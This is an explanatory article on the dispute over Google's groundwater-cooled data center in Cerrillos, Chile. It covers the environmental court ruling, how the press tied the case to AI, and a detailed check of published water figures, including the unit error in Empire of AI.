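# The Cerrillos data center dispute and the debate over AI's water use

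## What was the dispute over Google's data center in Cerrillos?

Cerrillos is a district of about 88,000 people in Santiago, the capital of Chile. In 2019, during a long drought, Google proposed to build a $200 million data center there and cool it with groundwater. Residents organized against the plan, and the municipality challenged it in court. In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the project's permit, and that September Google gave up the water-cooled design. Journalists and academics have since cited the case as an example of artificial intelligence's use of water, energy and land, though their figures sometimes differ.

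Central Chile, where 70% of the country's people live, has had a permanent water deficit since 2010, according to IPS's *Chile Aims to Become a Latin American Hub for Data Storage* (2025). In 2022, the government announced plans to ration water in the capital, which could have meant day-long cuts rotating around the city, TIME reported. In 2005, before the drought, the national water authority (the Dirección General de Aguas, or DGA) found that the Santiago Central Aquifer, the groundwater beneath the capital, did not refill fast enough to keep up with existing and foreseeable pumping, according to the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental's *Sentencia R 271 2020 Acum. R N° 270 2020* (2024), the judgment that decided the Cerrillos case. The DGA restricted new extraction from the aquifer that year and prohibited new water rights there in November 2019. People and companies kept the rights they already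 held and could still sell them or, with the DGA's approval, move them to other wells.

### The plan and its opponents

Google already had one data center in Santiago, in Quilicura on the northern outskirts, which has run since 2015 and also cools its servers by evaporating water. It planned to build the second on 23 hectares in Cerrillos. *Gobernanza y paradigma de los data centers*, a presentation on the case by the law lecturer Montes Cáceres, lists two data center buildings, a substation with an underground power line, cooling towers, offices, and emergency generators with 871 tonnes of diesel. Google's Chilean subsidiary, Inversiones y Servicios Dataluna, filed the papers.

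When residents learned of the proposal, some of them formed the Movimiento Socioambiental Comunitario por el Agua y el Territorio, or MOSACAT. Tania Rodríguez, one of the founders, and other activists went through all the company's documentation, according to the news site Rest of World, whose article Wildcats and Black Sheep reposted as *US Tech Giants Building Dozens of Data Centers In Chile* (2024). In a filing of 347 pages they found the number that has followed the project ever since: 169 liters of water per second. (Quilicura has an opposition group of its own, which García Domínguez (2025), in *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos*, studies alongside MOSACAT.)

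### What 169 liters per second means

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a cooling system has to remove from the building. The original Cerrillos design would have used evaporative cooling, in which water absorbs the heat and flows to cooling towers, where part of it evaporates. Evaporation cools the remaining water, which then recirculates, and the operator adds fresh water to replace what the towers lost. Air cooling, which uses fans and air-cooled condensers, needs little or no water on site but usually uses more electricity. Google says it uses water because water cooling helps reduce energy use and the associated carbon emissions compared with air cooling.

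There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 169 liters per second comes to about 14.6 million liters a day, or about 5.33 billion liters over 365 days. Zuñiga Barroso (2024), in *Impacto ambiental de la industria digital data center*, a master's thesis on the Cerrillos case, converts 228 liters per second into a little more than 7 million liters a year. The correct figure is about 7.2 billion, roughly a thousand times as much.

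The 228 figure is also real, but it refers to Google's water rights. *ORD. N° 158* (Ríos Ríos, 2020), a letter from the DGA's regional director to the environmental authorities, explained that those rights totaled 228 liters per second and that the company planned to use 169 of them. Google's environmental filing treated 169 as the maximum flow, so the figure of 5.33 billion liters assumes that the pumps run at their permitted maximum every second of the year. Nobody can say what the plant would have used in practice, because Google never built it.

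A data center can use far less water than its permit allows, as Google's site in Quilicura shows. Rest of World saw official documents that allowed the site to take 50 liters per second from wells by 2018. TIME put its actual consumption at just over 100 million gallons a year, or about 12 liters per second, roughly a quarter of the permitted amount. TIME also wrote that Google was authorized to extract more than 14 times as much water in Cerrillos, but that figure compares the Cerrillos permit with Quilicura's actual use. The Cerrillos permit was about 3.4 times as large as Quilicura's, which is still a lot of water for one site in a drought.

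### Where the water would have come from

Accounts disagree about the source of the water. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao describes it as the public drinking water supply. The official documents list three wells on the site that reach into the Santiago Central Aquifer. Google's water rights were originally for four other wells in the same aquifer, and on April 30, 2019, the DGA authorized the company to transfer the rights to Cerrillos. The rights were consumptive, meaning the company did not have to return the water, and it could use them permanently and continuously.

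The data center would therefore not have drawn on the water mains. But the aquifer it would have used also feeds important wells of the region's water utilities, as Zuñiga Barroso notes, and supplies a large part of the population, according to Belaich (2026) in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*. Residents therefore had reason to worry about their tap water.

### The environmental review

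Chilean law requires companies to submit certain kinds of projects to the Environmental Assessment Service (SEA). The Cerrillos project had to be submitted mainly because of its high-voltage power line, not its servers or water use. A project that would cause significant harm, such as to the quantity or quality of water, needs a full environmental impact study. Any other project needs only a shorter declaration, in which the company must show that it will cause no such harm. Google's subsidiary filed a declaration, and the central question in the later lawsuit was whether it had shown that the project would not significantly harm the aquifer.

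The SEA accepted the declaration for review on July 19, 2019. A month later, residents asked it to open a formal public participation process. Their request had 342 signatures by Zuñiga Barroso's count, but the SEA rejected it because it arrived late.

The DGA kept asking for better evidence. In August 2019 it pointed out that water was scarce, that the aquifer was already under restriction, and that holding a water right did not excuse a company from assessing the effects of using it. It asked again in November. On January 31, 2020, it criticized the company's model for leaving out direct recharge of the aquifer, and wrote that it could not rule out that a 60-centimeter fall in the water level would be a significant adverse effect. It concluded that the company had not shown that the project did not need a full impact study.

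A week later the DGA had changed its position. The SEA had asked it to clarify its remarks, and on February 7 Ríos Ríos replied with a new argument. In Chile, owners who leave water rights unused have to pay a fee. The DGA's records since 2007 showed no such fee for the four original rights, so presumably someone had been pumping that water all along. If so, Google's wells would only move the extraction to another place in the same aquifer and would have no environmental effect. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an inference from billing records, and Ríos Ríos conceded that completing the analysis would require field data from before the transfer. Ríos Ríos also called the company's hydrogeological information deficient and said that pumping would lower the level in other people's wells. The DGA's conditions were monthly monitoring and, if the water fell further than the model predicted,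 immediate corrective steps such as returning some of it to the ground or switching to a technology that used less water.

The regional evaluation commission approved the project on February 24, 2020. It took 50 minutes that day to back three investments worth a total of $461 million, including Google's, according to La Tercera's *Google Chile* page.

### The lawsuit and the change of design

In April 2020 a group of 14 residents and the municipality of Cerrillos separately asked the SEA to invalidate the permit. The SEA refused in October, and both went to the environmental court in late 2020. The court declared the residents' claim inadmissible over a defect in their lawyer's authorization, but the Supreme Court ordered it to take the case. The environmental court then declined to suspend the permit while the case ran because it saw no imminent and irreparable harm.

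It set a hearing for December 2021, which the parties asked to postpone by 90 days. On February 16, 2022, the company told the SEA that it wanted to replace the water-based cooling towers with air-cooled chillers and so stop using the three wells. Rodríguez told TIME that Google had agreed to this after several meetings, and that a non-binding local referendum was the turning point. In June, the SEA decided that the change did not need its own environmental review.

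The municipality withdrew from the case, explaining that the project would no longer cool its servers with groundwater. So did 13 of the 14 residents, leaving only Claudia Fuentes Lizama. The company argued that she had no standing to sue, partly because she now lived in another district, and that her complaint about water was no longer relevant. Her lawyer tried to resign from the case. Only the lawyers for the SEA and the company spoke at the hearing.

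### What the court decided

She won, in part. The judgment bears the date of February 26, 2024. (Other accounts differ: Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) puts the decision a day later, and the summary in Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits, puts it in September.)

The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental examined the original design, even though Google said it no longer wanted that cooling system. The judges reasoned that the SEA's 2022 reply settled only whether the modification needed a review. It did not amend the 2020 permit, which still described a water-cooled plant.

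The court rejected several of the complaints, including those about road access and a possible water treatment plant, but sided with Fuentes Lizama on the aquifer. It reasoned that the two official limits on new extraction showed how vulnerable the aquifer was, so the review should have considered it in its worst possible condition, which meant taking climate change into account. The court acknowledged that no law or regulation at the time expressly required this. It derived the duty from the preventive and precautionary principles of environmental law, and cited research on Chile's "mega-drought" and falling groundwater in the center of the country. It also found the DGA's position contradictory, because the agency had insisted in 2019 that a water right does not replace an assessment, then cleared the project in 2020 on the ground that someone was probably already using the rights. The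 court concluded that even strict monitoring conditions could not make up for the missing analysis.

The court faulted the review because the company and the authorities had not adequately ruled out significant effects on the aquifer and had not considered climate change. It did not find that the data center would exhaust Santiago's water or even cause significant harm. A better study might have shown the danger to be large or small.

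The court annulled only part of the permit. It sent the review back to an earlier stage so that the company could add, "if appropriate", the effects of climate change on the aquifer, considering a possible change of cooling system. It suspended the rest of the permit in the meantime, so Google could not build until the SEA's process produced a supplementary decision.

Instead of revising its old application, Google announced on September 17, 2024 that "a new process will start from scratch", as Associated Press' *Google to pause plans for big data center in Chile* (2024) reported. The site would stay the same, but the new design would use air cooling, according to bne IntelliNews' *Google scraps $200mn Chile data centre plan over environmental concerns* (2024). The local news site La Batalla reported in 2024 that the mayor of Cerrillos, Lorena Facuse, rejected the air-cooled project as well.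 The air-cooled version came back in 2026.

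## How did reporters turn a local dispute into a story about AI?

Foreign reporters first covered Cerrillos as a dispute about drought and internet services. In 2023 they mentioned AI only as a reason to expect more data centers. TIME linked the Cerrillos project itself to AI in September 2024, more than two years after Google had asked to drop the water-cooled design. There is little evidence that the original plan had much to do with AI, and some of the water figures printed in stories about it are for another project.

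### Drought and the cloud, 2023

In 2023 the bigger story was in Uruguay, where Google planned a data center in Canelones, near the capital, Montevideo. The country was suffering its worst drought in 74 years, and the government was mixing salty water into the drinking supply, Livingstone (2023) reported that July in the Guardian's *‘It’s pillage’: thirsty Uruguayans decry Google’s plan to exploit water supply*. In September Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported that Google's first plans for Uruguay called for 7.6 million liters of water a day, as much as 55,000 people in Montevideo use. That number would later cause trouble. Business Day's *Thirsty data centres leave Latin Americans parched* (2023) brought the report to readers in South Africa.

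Context gave Chile only a few lines, as one example of opposition to data centers around the world, and did not name Cerrillos. It reported that residents and authorities had filed a complaint in 2020, that Google had committed to other cooling methods, and that the project was on hold. Context attributed the industry's growth mainly to the pandemic, which had multiplied video calls, photo-sharing and social media use. It mentioned AI once, alongside self-driving cars, as something that could lead to further expansion.

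In November 2023 the environmental news site Mongabay paired the two countries again. This time it gave Cerrillos its own paragraph, which included the figure of 169 liters per second and the non-binding local referendum. Mongabay credited the referendum with persuading Google to change the cooling system. The long article argued against "data colonialism", the practice of putting data centers wherever water and electricity are cheap and environmental rules are lax. Mongabay expected AI to increase demand, and quoted the engineer Shaolei Ren on the growth of Google's and Microsoft's water use in 2022. But its example of someone the water would serve was a teenager in Los Angeles watching TikTok videos.

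### AI enters the coverage, 2024

The environmental court's ruling in February 2024 renewed press coverage of the Cerrillos dispute. Mendoza (2024), in *Chile puts brakes on Google data center over environmental concerns*, covered the ruling for Semafor and added a section on tech companies' rising water use "as AI demand surges". It included an academic's estimate that 10 to 50 ChatGPT responses use about half a liter of water. Mendoza did not claim that the Chilean servers would run AI, but the article presented the two subjects together. Mendoza also wrote, incorrectly, that the court had found the original assessment sufficient. The court had partly annulled the permit because the assessment was inadequate.

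A month later, Mongabay put AI in a headline, *Critics fear catastrophic energy crisis as AI is outsourced to Latin America* (2024). The article opens with an example from Querétaro, Mexico, where the Oxford researcher Ana Valdivia had met rural people protesting over access to water.

Not all coverage made the dispute about AI. *U.S tech giants are building dozens of data centers in Chile* (Urquieta and Dib, 2024), a Rest of World article that Wildcats and Black Sheep reposted, never mentioned it. Urquieta and Dib wrote the article after Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, announced 28 new data centers, and they used Cerrillos as a precedent for residents opposing Amazon and Microsoft elsewhere in Santiago. The architect Marina Otero Verzier told them the case was paradigmatic. Tania Rodríguez of MOSACAT called the industry's expansion "extractivism", a common Latin American term for economies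 in which outsiders take natural resources and leave little behind.

Earlier articles had mentioned AI alongside the case, but Harry Booth's *Tania Rodríguez* (2024) presented the Cerrillos plan as part of a worldwide effort by Google and its competitors to build the data centers that AI needs. The article was an entry in TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Booth also reported, citing the Uruguayan researcher and activist Daniel Pena, that MOSACAT had helped inspire the protests in Uruguay.

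Even after that, not all coverage of Cerrillos was about AI. In October 2024, AFP's *Drought forces Big Tech to rethink thirsty LatAm data centers* described data centers as places that store data from phones and tablets. The article used Cerrillos and Canelones to argue that drought and local pressure were forcing companies to redesign their projects. Google had switched to air cooling in both places.

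### An example for other countries

By 2025, reporters usually framed the dispute as a story about AI. El País and the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, spent ten months investigating more than a dozen large data centers in Mexico, Chile and Spain for the Pulitzer Center's *The Backyard of AI* (2025). The Chilean part opens and closes in La Pincoya, a neighborhood in the north of Santiago where residents oppose an Amazon data center and a power line they link to it. In between, it presents Cerrillos as the place where opposition worked. Researchers told the reporters that the Cerrillos case was "virtually unique" in the world and had made companies more cautious about local opposition. The second claim is harder to check because the article names none of these researchers and says only that such caution "could explain" Amazon's behavior in La Pincoya.

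The El País account includes local history that most of the AI coverage leaves out. Rodríguez recalled that the campaign began during Chile's mass protests in late 2019 and drew energy from them. Cerrillos had been due to host that year's United Nations climate conference, which moved to Madrid because of the unrest.

In June 2026 the case reached Indian readers through *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*, an interview in the environmental magazine Down To Earth. Rüsberg asked Rodríguez and another MOSACAT member, Rodrigo Cavieres, what happened when technology companies "tried to build AI infrastructure in their country". The interview was prompted by a decision in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which had just given Google's planned one-gigawatt data center a rare license that lets the company buy and manage electricity within its project area.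 Rüsberg presented Chile, which has had a national data center plan since 2024, as further along in the same process.

The Guardian has published several articles that appear to cover Cerrillos but are mostly about other places. Livingstone's article is about Uruguay, and a May 2026 report centers on the wetland in Quilicura. *Data Centers Meet Resistance Over Environmental Concerns as AI Boom Spreads* (2025), published between the two, is an interview with the researcher Paz Peña, who discussed Chile at length without naming Cerrillos or MOSACAT. The court case she described in detail was in Uruguay.

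### Was it an AI project?

Google proposed the data center in 2019, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Before ChatGPT, companies designed data centers for search engines, email and online shopping, according to the Pulitzer Center investigation. By that chronology, the original Cerrillos design belongs to the earlier period, even though the investigation has AI in its title. Google similarly said its planned data center in Uruguay would serve Search, Gmail and YouTube. TIME connected the Cerrillos project to AI most directly, but it cited no filing or statement from Google about what the servers there would run.

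The dispute still had some connection to AI. Google was using machine learning in search and translation well before 2019, so a data center planned before ChatGPT could have run AI too. Operators also replace their servers, so if Google had built the site on schedule, it would probably be running some generative AI today and would still have permission to pump 169 liters of water per second.

But that argument is about what the building might have become. Google sized the cooling system for a 2019 design, so it doesn't show how much water an AI data center of the same size would need. The air-cooled version could more reasonably be called an AI data center because Google proposed it during the AI boom, but the well-known water figures do not apply to it. Articles that present 169 liters per second as AI's demand for water combine the first plan's cooling system with the second plan's likely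 purpose.

The residents campaigned about water rather than AI. Sebastián Lehuedé, a lecturer at King's College London who interviewed the activists, told the newsletter Disconnect that many people in Cerrillos were at first happy that Google had chosen them. The activists needed engineers to help them understand what 169 liters per second meant. They then chose to focus on water and leave aside issues such as privacy, because water was more shocking to their neighbors. Asked about the AI boom, Lehuedé doubted that communities were very aware of how it affected data centers' use of water and energy.

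### How academics framed the case

Lehuedé studies AI and environmental justice, and came to Cerrillos through that work. Lehuedé's presentation to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, *Data Centre Activism in Chile & Beyond*, placed the dispute in the context of the "explosive growth" of data centers with AI. In the slides, Lehuedé asks what happens to environmental effects less concrete than water, a fair question about a campaign that chose water because it was a forceful issue. The slides also contain a serious error, the claim that the data center would use as much water in a day as all of Cerrillos uses in a year. Even at the permitted maximum, a day's water shared among Cerrillos's 88,000 people comes to about 166 liters each, or less than half a liter a day over a year.

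Tironi and Albornoz (2025), in *Divergent Futures in a Damaged Territory*, drew on interviews and residents' mobilization to argue that the two sides disagreed about both water and what counts as progress. They say Chilean promoters present data centers as inevitable and urgent, while opponents imagine a different future for the same place. Their argument concerns the promises people attach to the buildings, so it depends less on what the servers would have run. Those promises have changed since the dispute began. In 2018, as Context reported, President Sebastián Piñera welcomed the expansion of Google's first Chilean data center as part of the "fourth industrial revolution", whereas Tironi and Albornoz describe a country where the promise is now AI.

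García Domínguez's article in the Colombian journal *Controversia* examines how technology companies, local political institutions and neighborhood movements dealt with one another in Quilicura and Cerrillos, and lists "digital colonialism" as a keyword. The term is close to Mongabay's "data colonialism", the charge that companies from rich countries use poorer countries' water, land and power to run services whose profits go elsewhere. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI wants our water* (2025), a commentary written for Project Syndicate, goes further and compares cooling water to the silver and soy that outsiders once took from the region.

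Part of this is easy to support. Google told people in Uruguay that the data center there would serve users worldwide, and Mongabay reported that a center using as much electricity as a small city may need only about 30 employees. Rodríguez's complaint that companies come to the outskirts for the cheaper land is also plausible.

Other evidence fits the colonial picture less well. Lehuedé told Disconnect that many of the Cerrillos activists used Gmail and held meetings on Google's video service. Some Chilean communities that Peña interviewed did not see the technology companies as the enemy. They lived among heavy polluters and hoped that a company worried about its reputation would raise the standard for the others. The El País investigation found that residents of Aragón, Spain, had similar complaints about secrecy, expropriated land and new wells. Cheap land and weak local bargaining power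 seem to explain at least as much as the divide between rich and poor countries.

### Which published figures hold up?

Most of the numbers printed about Cerrillos are real, but they measure different things.

| Published figure | Where it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 169 liters per second | Mongabay, Disconnect | The maximum flow in Google's environmental filing |
| 228 liters per second | Wildcats and Black Sheep | The water rights Google held |
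| 7 billion liters a year | Wildcats and Black Sheep, AFP | Roughly those rights, used without a pause all year |
| The annual use of 80,000 people | AFP | A comparison with the 7 billion liters |
| More than 14 times Quilicura | TIME | The Cerrillos permit against Quilicura's actual use |
| 7.6 million liters a day | Mendoza, Heinrich Böll Foundation | Google's early plan for Uruguay |

The first three rows show why one article can report five billion liters a year and another seven billion. AFP's comparison works out to about 240 liters per person per day, which is believable for a city district. But AFP wrote that the cooling system "would consume" 7 billion liters. That figure was an upper limit, and it was higher than the maximum flow in Google's own filing.

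Household comparisons are less reliable. In *Chile’s AI Data Centers Are Draining Ancient Wetlands Dry*, Myle equated the Cerrillos water rights of 228 liters per second with the needs of 40,000 households, or about 490 liters per household per day. The same article equated the 461 million liters that Google used in Quilicura in 2024 with the needs of 8,500 households, or about 150 liters per household per day. At the second rate, the Cerrillos water rights would supply more than 130,000 households.

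TIME's multiple of more than 14 is too high because it compares a permit with actual use. Comparing the two permits gives 3.4. The Rest of World article understates the difference. It says MOSACAT realized that Cerrillos would use about twice as much water as Quilicura, but the article's own figures of 228 and 50 liters per second give a multiple of more than four and a half.

Mendoza very probably took the figure of 7.6 million liters a day for Cerrillos from a passage about Uruguay. Mongabay had reported that campaigners in Uruguay learned only by going to court that the cooling towers planned there would need 7.6 million liters of potable water a day. Three months later Mendoza, who listed Mongabay as a source, wrote that Google had revealed the same amount for Cerrillos "after a previous court fight". Both accounts include the number, the word "potable" and a court fight. AFP's figure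 for the Uruguayan plan is also close to the disputed number, at 2.7 billion liters a year, or about 7.4 million a day.

The mistake makes the Chilean plan look smaller than it was, since the permitted maximum in Cerrillos was about 14.6 million liters a day. Even with the lower number, the Heinrich Böll Foundation commentary claimed that the data center would use about as much water in a day as the community uses in a year. If that were true, each resident would use only about a quarter of a liter a day.

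The figure was still circulating in October 2026, when Meredith Anlan Wang opened *AI’s Boom is Paid in Water* (2026) with it in Columbia Political Review. The article presented the court's partial annulment of the permit as the latest development in the case. Five days earlier, BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026) had reported that the new version of the project would not need an environmental review.

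## What did Empire of AI get wrong, and what is the right figure?

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI and the AI industry, Karen Hao wrote that Google's data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the residents of Cerrillos. The right figure is about 1.05 times, and only if the data center pumped its permitted maximum all year. Hao corrected the sentence in December 2025, after the blogger Andy Masley noticed that the number was impossible. Hao and Masley still disagree about how much water the data center would have used in practice. Judging by Google's other sites, it would have used between a fifth and two-fifths as much as the residents.

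### The book's argument

Hao objects to building AI with ever more data and ever larger computers, an approach she calls "scale-at-all-costs", and compares the companies that do this to colonial empires. Around the time of publication, the host of Democracy Now! read out a passage from her book in an interview also titled *Empire of AI*. In that passage, Hao grants that the companies do not engage in "the same overt violence" but writes that they too seize what they need, including artists' work, people's online posts, land, energy and water.

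Chapter 12 covers AI's environmental effects, and Cerrillos is its main example of a data center threatening a community's water. Hao told Democracy Now! that Chile had privatized most of its water under the dictatorship, and that Google chose a part of Santiago that still had a public supply. Residents believed Google would pay its taxes where its offices were registered, so they expected Cerrillos to get nothing in return.

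Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, objects to the book's comparison with colonial plunder as well as its water figure. He sees a data center's water use as part of an ordinary trade, in which a place gives up some water and gets an industry it can tax, and he argues that the comparison fails if the amount of water is modest. If the residents were right about taxes, his argument is weaker, because the district that bore the risk would not have collected the money. Hao's case also rests on evidence unrelated to water, such as the Kenyan workers who sorted violent and sexual text for OpenAI for a few dollars an hour.

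### The thousandfold error

The book's endnote, which Masley quotes, shows the calculation. Google's filing gave a flow of 169 liters per second, or 5,329,584,000 liters a year. SMAPA, the municipal water utility, reported that residential customers in Cerrillos used 5,097,946 liters in 2019. Dividing Google's annual figure by SMAPA's gives 1,045.

But SMAPA's number was in cubic meters, and a cubic meter is 1,000 liters. The residents had used about 5.1 billion liters, so the ratio is 1.045.

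Dividing by the population would have exposed the problem. Spread over 365 days and 88,000 people, 5,097,946 liters is about 0.16 liters per person per day, less than a glass of water for all drinking, cooking, washing and flushing. The corrected figure is about 159 liters per person per day, close to the Chilean urban average of 170 to 180 that Masley cites.

The book's figure for the data center's water use was correct as a maximum, but its figure for the residents' use was a thousand times too small. Some later accounts have misreported this error. For example, the Carnegie Endowment described a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) as explaining why a bestselling book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times", but the error was in a comparison between one unbuilt data center and the residents.

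### How the number got into the book

Masley runs an effective altruism organization in Washington and described himself to WIRED (2025) as "just some guy" interested in how the media covered AI and water. In his November 2025 post, he pointed out that a thousand times the residents' use would supply 88 million people, more than four times the population of Chile. He suspected a mix-up with cubic meters because he had found a SMAPA document that used them. The document listed 2019 consumption of 54,148,639 cubic meters across the utility's whole territory of about 650,000 people.

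Hao told Masley in the comments that she had suspected the same thing before publication. The figure came from SMAPA's reply to a freedom of information request, and it had seemed strange to her. A Chilean journalist who worked with her asked the utility whether it meant cubic meters, but SMAPA never answered. The two then consulted Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the dispute, though these sources probably knew no more about SMAPA's units than Hao did. They "corroborated" the number, and Hao used it.

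Several details in SMAPA's reply suggested that its figures were in cubic meters, not liters. It listed 35,322,547 for the residents of neighboring Maipú. Adding the Cerrillos figure gives 40.4 million, which is consistent with the utility's total of 54.1 million cubic meters. In liters, the two districts would account for less than a thousandth of that total. The reply also gave the Cerrillos figure to two decimal places, and no utility measures a district's water to the hundredth of a liter. Masley added that Cape Town still allowed each person 50 liters a day during its 2018 water emergency.

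Hao (2025) published the correction on December 17. The sentence now reads that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos" over a year. Hao took full responsibility and explained that the government document had used liters instead of cubic meters. In the translation she had posted in November, "liters" appears only in the request, and the table has no unit. The next day, Masley added a note to his post praising her for the corrections. By then the error had spread beyond the book, partly through Hao's interviews. She had told Democracy Now! that Google proposed to use "a thousand times more freshwater than that community used annually".

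### Was the error older than the book?

A similar claim was in print years earlier. In *Los costos de estar conectados*, an article apparently from 2022, Vallejos Calderón, a law student and member of an environmental group in Quilicura, wrote that drawing 169 liters per second for 24 hours would use as much water as the households of Cerrillos use in a year. Lehuedé makes the same comparison in undated slides for the United Nations, which mention September 2024 and so must be from that month or later.

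Misread units could explain this claim, but only roughly. At the permitted maximum, the plant would pump 14.6 million liters a day. If SMAPA's annual figure were 5.1 million liters, one day of pumping would equal almost three years of residents' use rather than one.

Someone may instead have confused days with years, as Vallejos Calderón does elsewhere in the same article. The annual total for Quilicura includes 640,813 liters for a data center owned by the Chilean company Sonda, but the text gives that figure as the data center's daily use.

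If activists and researchers already knew the claim, the people who corroborated Hao's number may have been repeating it rather than checking it, but this is a guess that no document confirms. Before the book came out, an October 2024 AFP article carried by TerraDaily had already made a roughly correct comparison, using annual figures for both sides.

### How much water would the plant have used?

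Once the units are corrected, the main disagreement is over whether the permitted maximum represents normal use. Masley argues that companies request enough water to cover the hottest day with every server running, so their actual use is always much lower. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, made the same argument to Latitude Media, saying that treating peak capacity as normal use is like assuming a car always travels at its top speed.

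Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is sound. Its data center with the highest water use, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, according to WIRED. The Cerrillos maximum was almost 3.9 million gallons a day.

To estimate normal use, Masley turned to Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon. He wrote that they had a permit for the same maximum amount but used 275 million gallons in a year, about a fifth of it. From this he estimated that Cerrillos would use around 1 million gallons, or 3.8 million liters, a day. He then miscalculated the annual total as 1.77 billion liters, but 3.8 million times 365 is 1.39 billion.

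The corrected total is 2.6% of the water SMAPA's customers used in 2019, close to Masley's 3%. It is 27% of what Cerrillos residents used at home, compared with Masley's 22%. He seems to have reached that figure by taking 3% of the 650,000 people the utility serves, which is 19,500, and dividing by Cerrillos's 88,000 residents. This understates the share because the utility's total includes businesses, which raises the average use per person.

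The Dalles is also a weaker precedent than Masley suggests. Ehrlich (2026), in *As Google's water demands grow*, reported that Google acquired a right to pump 3.88 million gallons of groundwater a day when it bought the site of a former aluminum smelter. The "permit" appears to be this right, but the data centers that used the 275 million gallons stood on other land and got their water from the city. If the permit is this right, Masley divided the data centers' water use by a right that belonged to a different property.

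The 275 million gallon figure is also a poor match for a limit on pumping, which applies to all the water pumped. It comes from Google's *Data Center Water Profile* (2023), which reports consumption in 2021, and Google subtracts the water it discharges. *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* (Rogoway, 2022) cites city records showing that the data centers took 355 million gallons that year. The difference is probably discharged water, so the larger figure is the better one to compare with the limit.

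Google's water use in The Dalles has also grown as the company has added buildings. It reached 434 million gallons in 2024, by the city's count, and about 550 million in 2025, according to Latitude Media. The 2025 figure is 39% of the smelter's water right, about twice the share Masley used.

Quilicura is a better comparison because it shares Cerrillos's climate and the original design's type of cooling. Its right to 50 liters of water per second equals 1.58 billion liters a year. Laurel Brown of Google put its 2024 consumption at 461 million liters, according to GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*, a September 2026 article from the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio. That is 29% of the right, up from about 25% in the previous two years, based on figures in BNamericas' *Google's water consumption at Chile datacenters rose in 2023* (2024). The comparison is imperfect because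 the site may withdraw more than it consumes, and some of its water may come from the mains rather than the wells, since BNamericas calls it potable.

Applying these rates to Cerrillos gives the following estimates.

| Assumption | Liters a year | Compared with residents' home use | Compared with all SMAPA customers' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum all year | 5.33 billion | 105% | 9.8% |
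| Same share as The Dalles in 2025 | 2.07 billion | 41% | 3.8% |
| Same share as Quilicura in 2024 | 1.56 billion | 31% | 2.9% |
| Masley's 1 million gallons a day, corrected | 1.39 billion | 27% | 2.6% |
| One-fifth of the maximum | 1.07 billion | 21% | 2.0% |

Hao declined to apply any discount. She argued that scientists have not agreed on one, so choosing a number for an unbuilt data center would be speculation, whereas Google itself had supplied the figure of 169 liters per second. She also noted that companies can ask for more water later. In Aragón, Spain, Amazon asked to raise the limit at three existing data centers by 48%, citing climate change. Google could also have asked for more in Cerrillos, since it held rights to 228 liters per second.

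These are good reasons to print the maximum, but Hao should also have told readers that the figure was a maximum. To use more water than the residents, the plant would have had to average about 96% of its limit, including nights and winters. "Could use" is technically accurate, but many readers will take it as a forecast.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's second correction was to a passage about AI's water use worldwide. The book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, half of what the United Kingdom consumes. The numbers came from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a paper by researchers at the University of California, Riverside. But the paper gave them as withdrawal, which is the water that AI would take from rivers, aquifers and other sources, including water later returned.

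The researchers projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion, as Masley pointed out. Consumption is only about 9% of withdrawal because the paper counts water used by the power plants that supply the electricity, many of which take in large volumes for cooling and return most of it. Masley says this water goes back "unaffected", which is a little too strong, since it is usually warmer.

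The original passage also stressed that data centers often need drinking water, so a reader could easily have assumed that all 1.7 trillion gallons would be drinkable. Masley calculated that only about 3% would be. (Elsewhere in the post he gives half that, after applying an American average to the whole world.)

Hao changed "consume" to "use", explained that the total included water for generating electricity, and compared it with British withdrawals instead. The new passage is accurate, but it still gives only the larger number, and most readers probably don't know that "use" here includes water that goes back to the river.

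The distinction matters less in Cerrillos, where the cooling towers would have evaporated much of the water and Google did not have to return the rest.

### Is AI's water use a serious problem?

Masley argues in *The AI water issue is fake* that AI's water use is not a problem at the national, local or personal level. His national case is strong. He estimated that American data centers of all kinds used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of what the country consumed (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google also says the country's data centers use less than 1% as much water as Americans put on their lawns.

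Such estimates depend heavily on whether they include the water used by power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, while researchers put their indirect use, through electricity generation, at about 200 billion, according to Latitude Media. Jonathan Koomey, who coauthored a recent paper from the laboratory on AI and water, told WIRED that he increasingly favors leaving out indirect use because people rarely count it for other industries.

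The totals are also growing quickly. The laboratory projected that direct use would nearly double by 2028, to 33 billion gallons, though Latitude Media calls this a quadrupling. A Greenpeace study cited by the Heinrich Böll Foundation projects that data centers will consume 664 billion liters a year by 2030, up from 239 billion in 2024. Google's own consumption rose 34% in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons, more than double the 2021 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

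Masley's argument is weaker at the local level. Water is expensive to move, so an industry that uses 0.2% of a country's water can still use a large share of one town's. In The Dalles, Google used about a third of the city's water in 2024 and nearly 40% in 2025. Ehrlich noted in a follow-up, *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (2026), that Oregon has classed the area's groundwater as critical since 1959. The city wants to triple the size of its reservoir, though officials deny that Google is the reason.

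Still, Ehrlich did not report that Google had caused a shortage there. Groundwater levels stabilized after the smelter closed. Masley says he has found no place in America where a data center's normal operation has harmed access to water.

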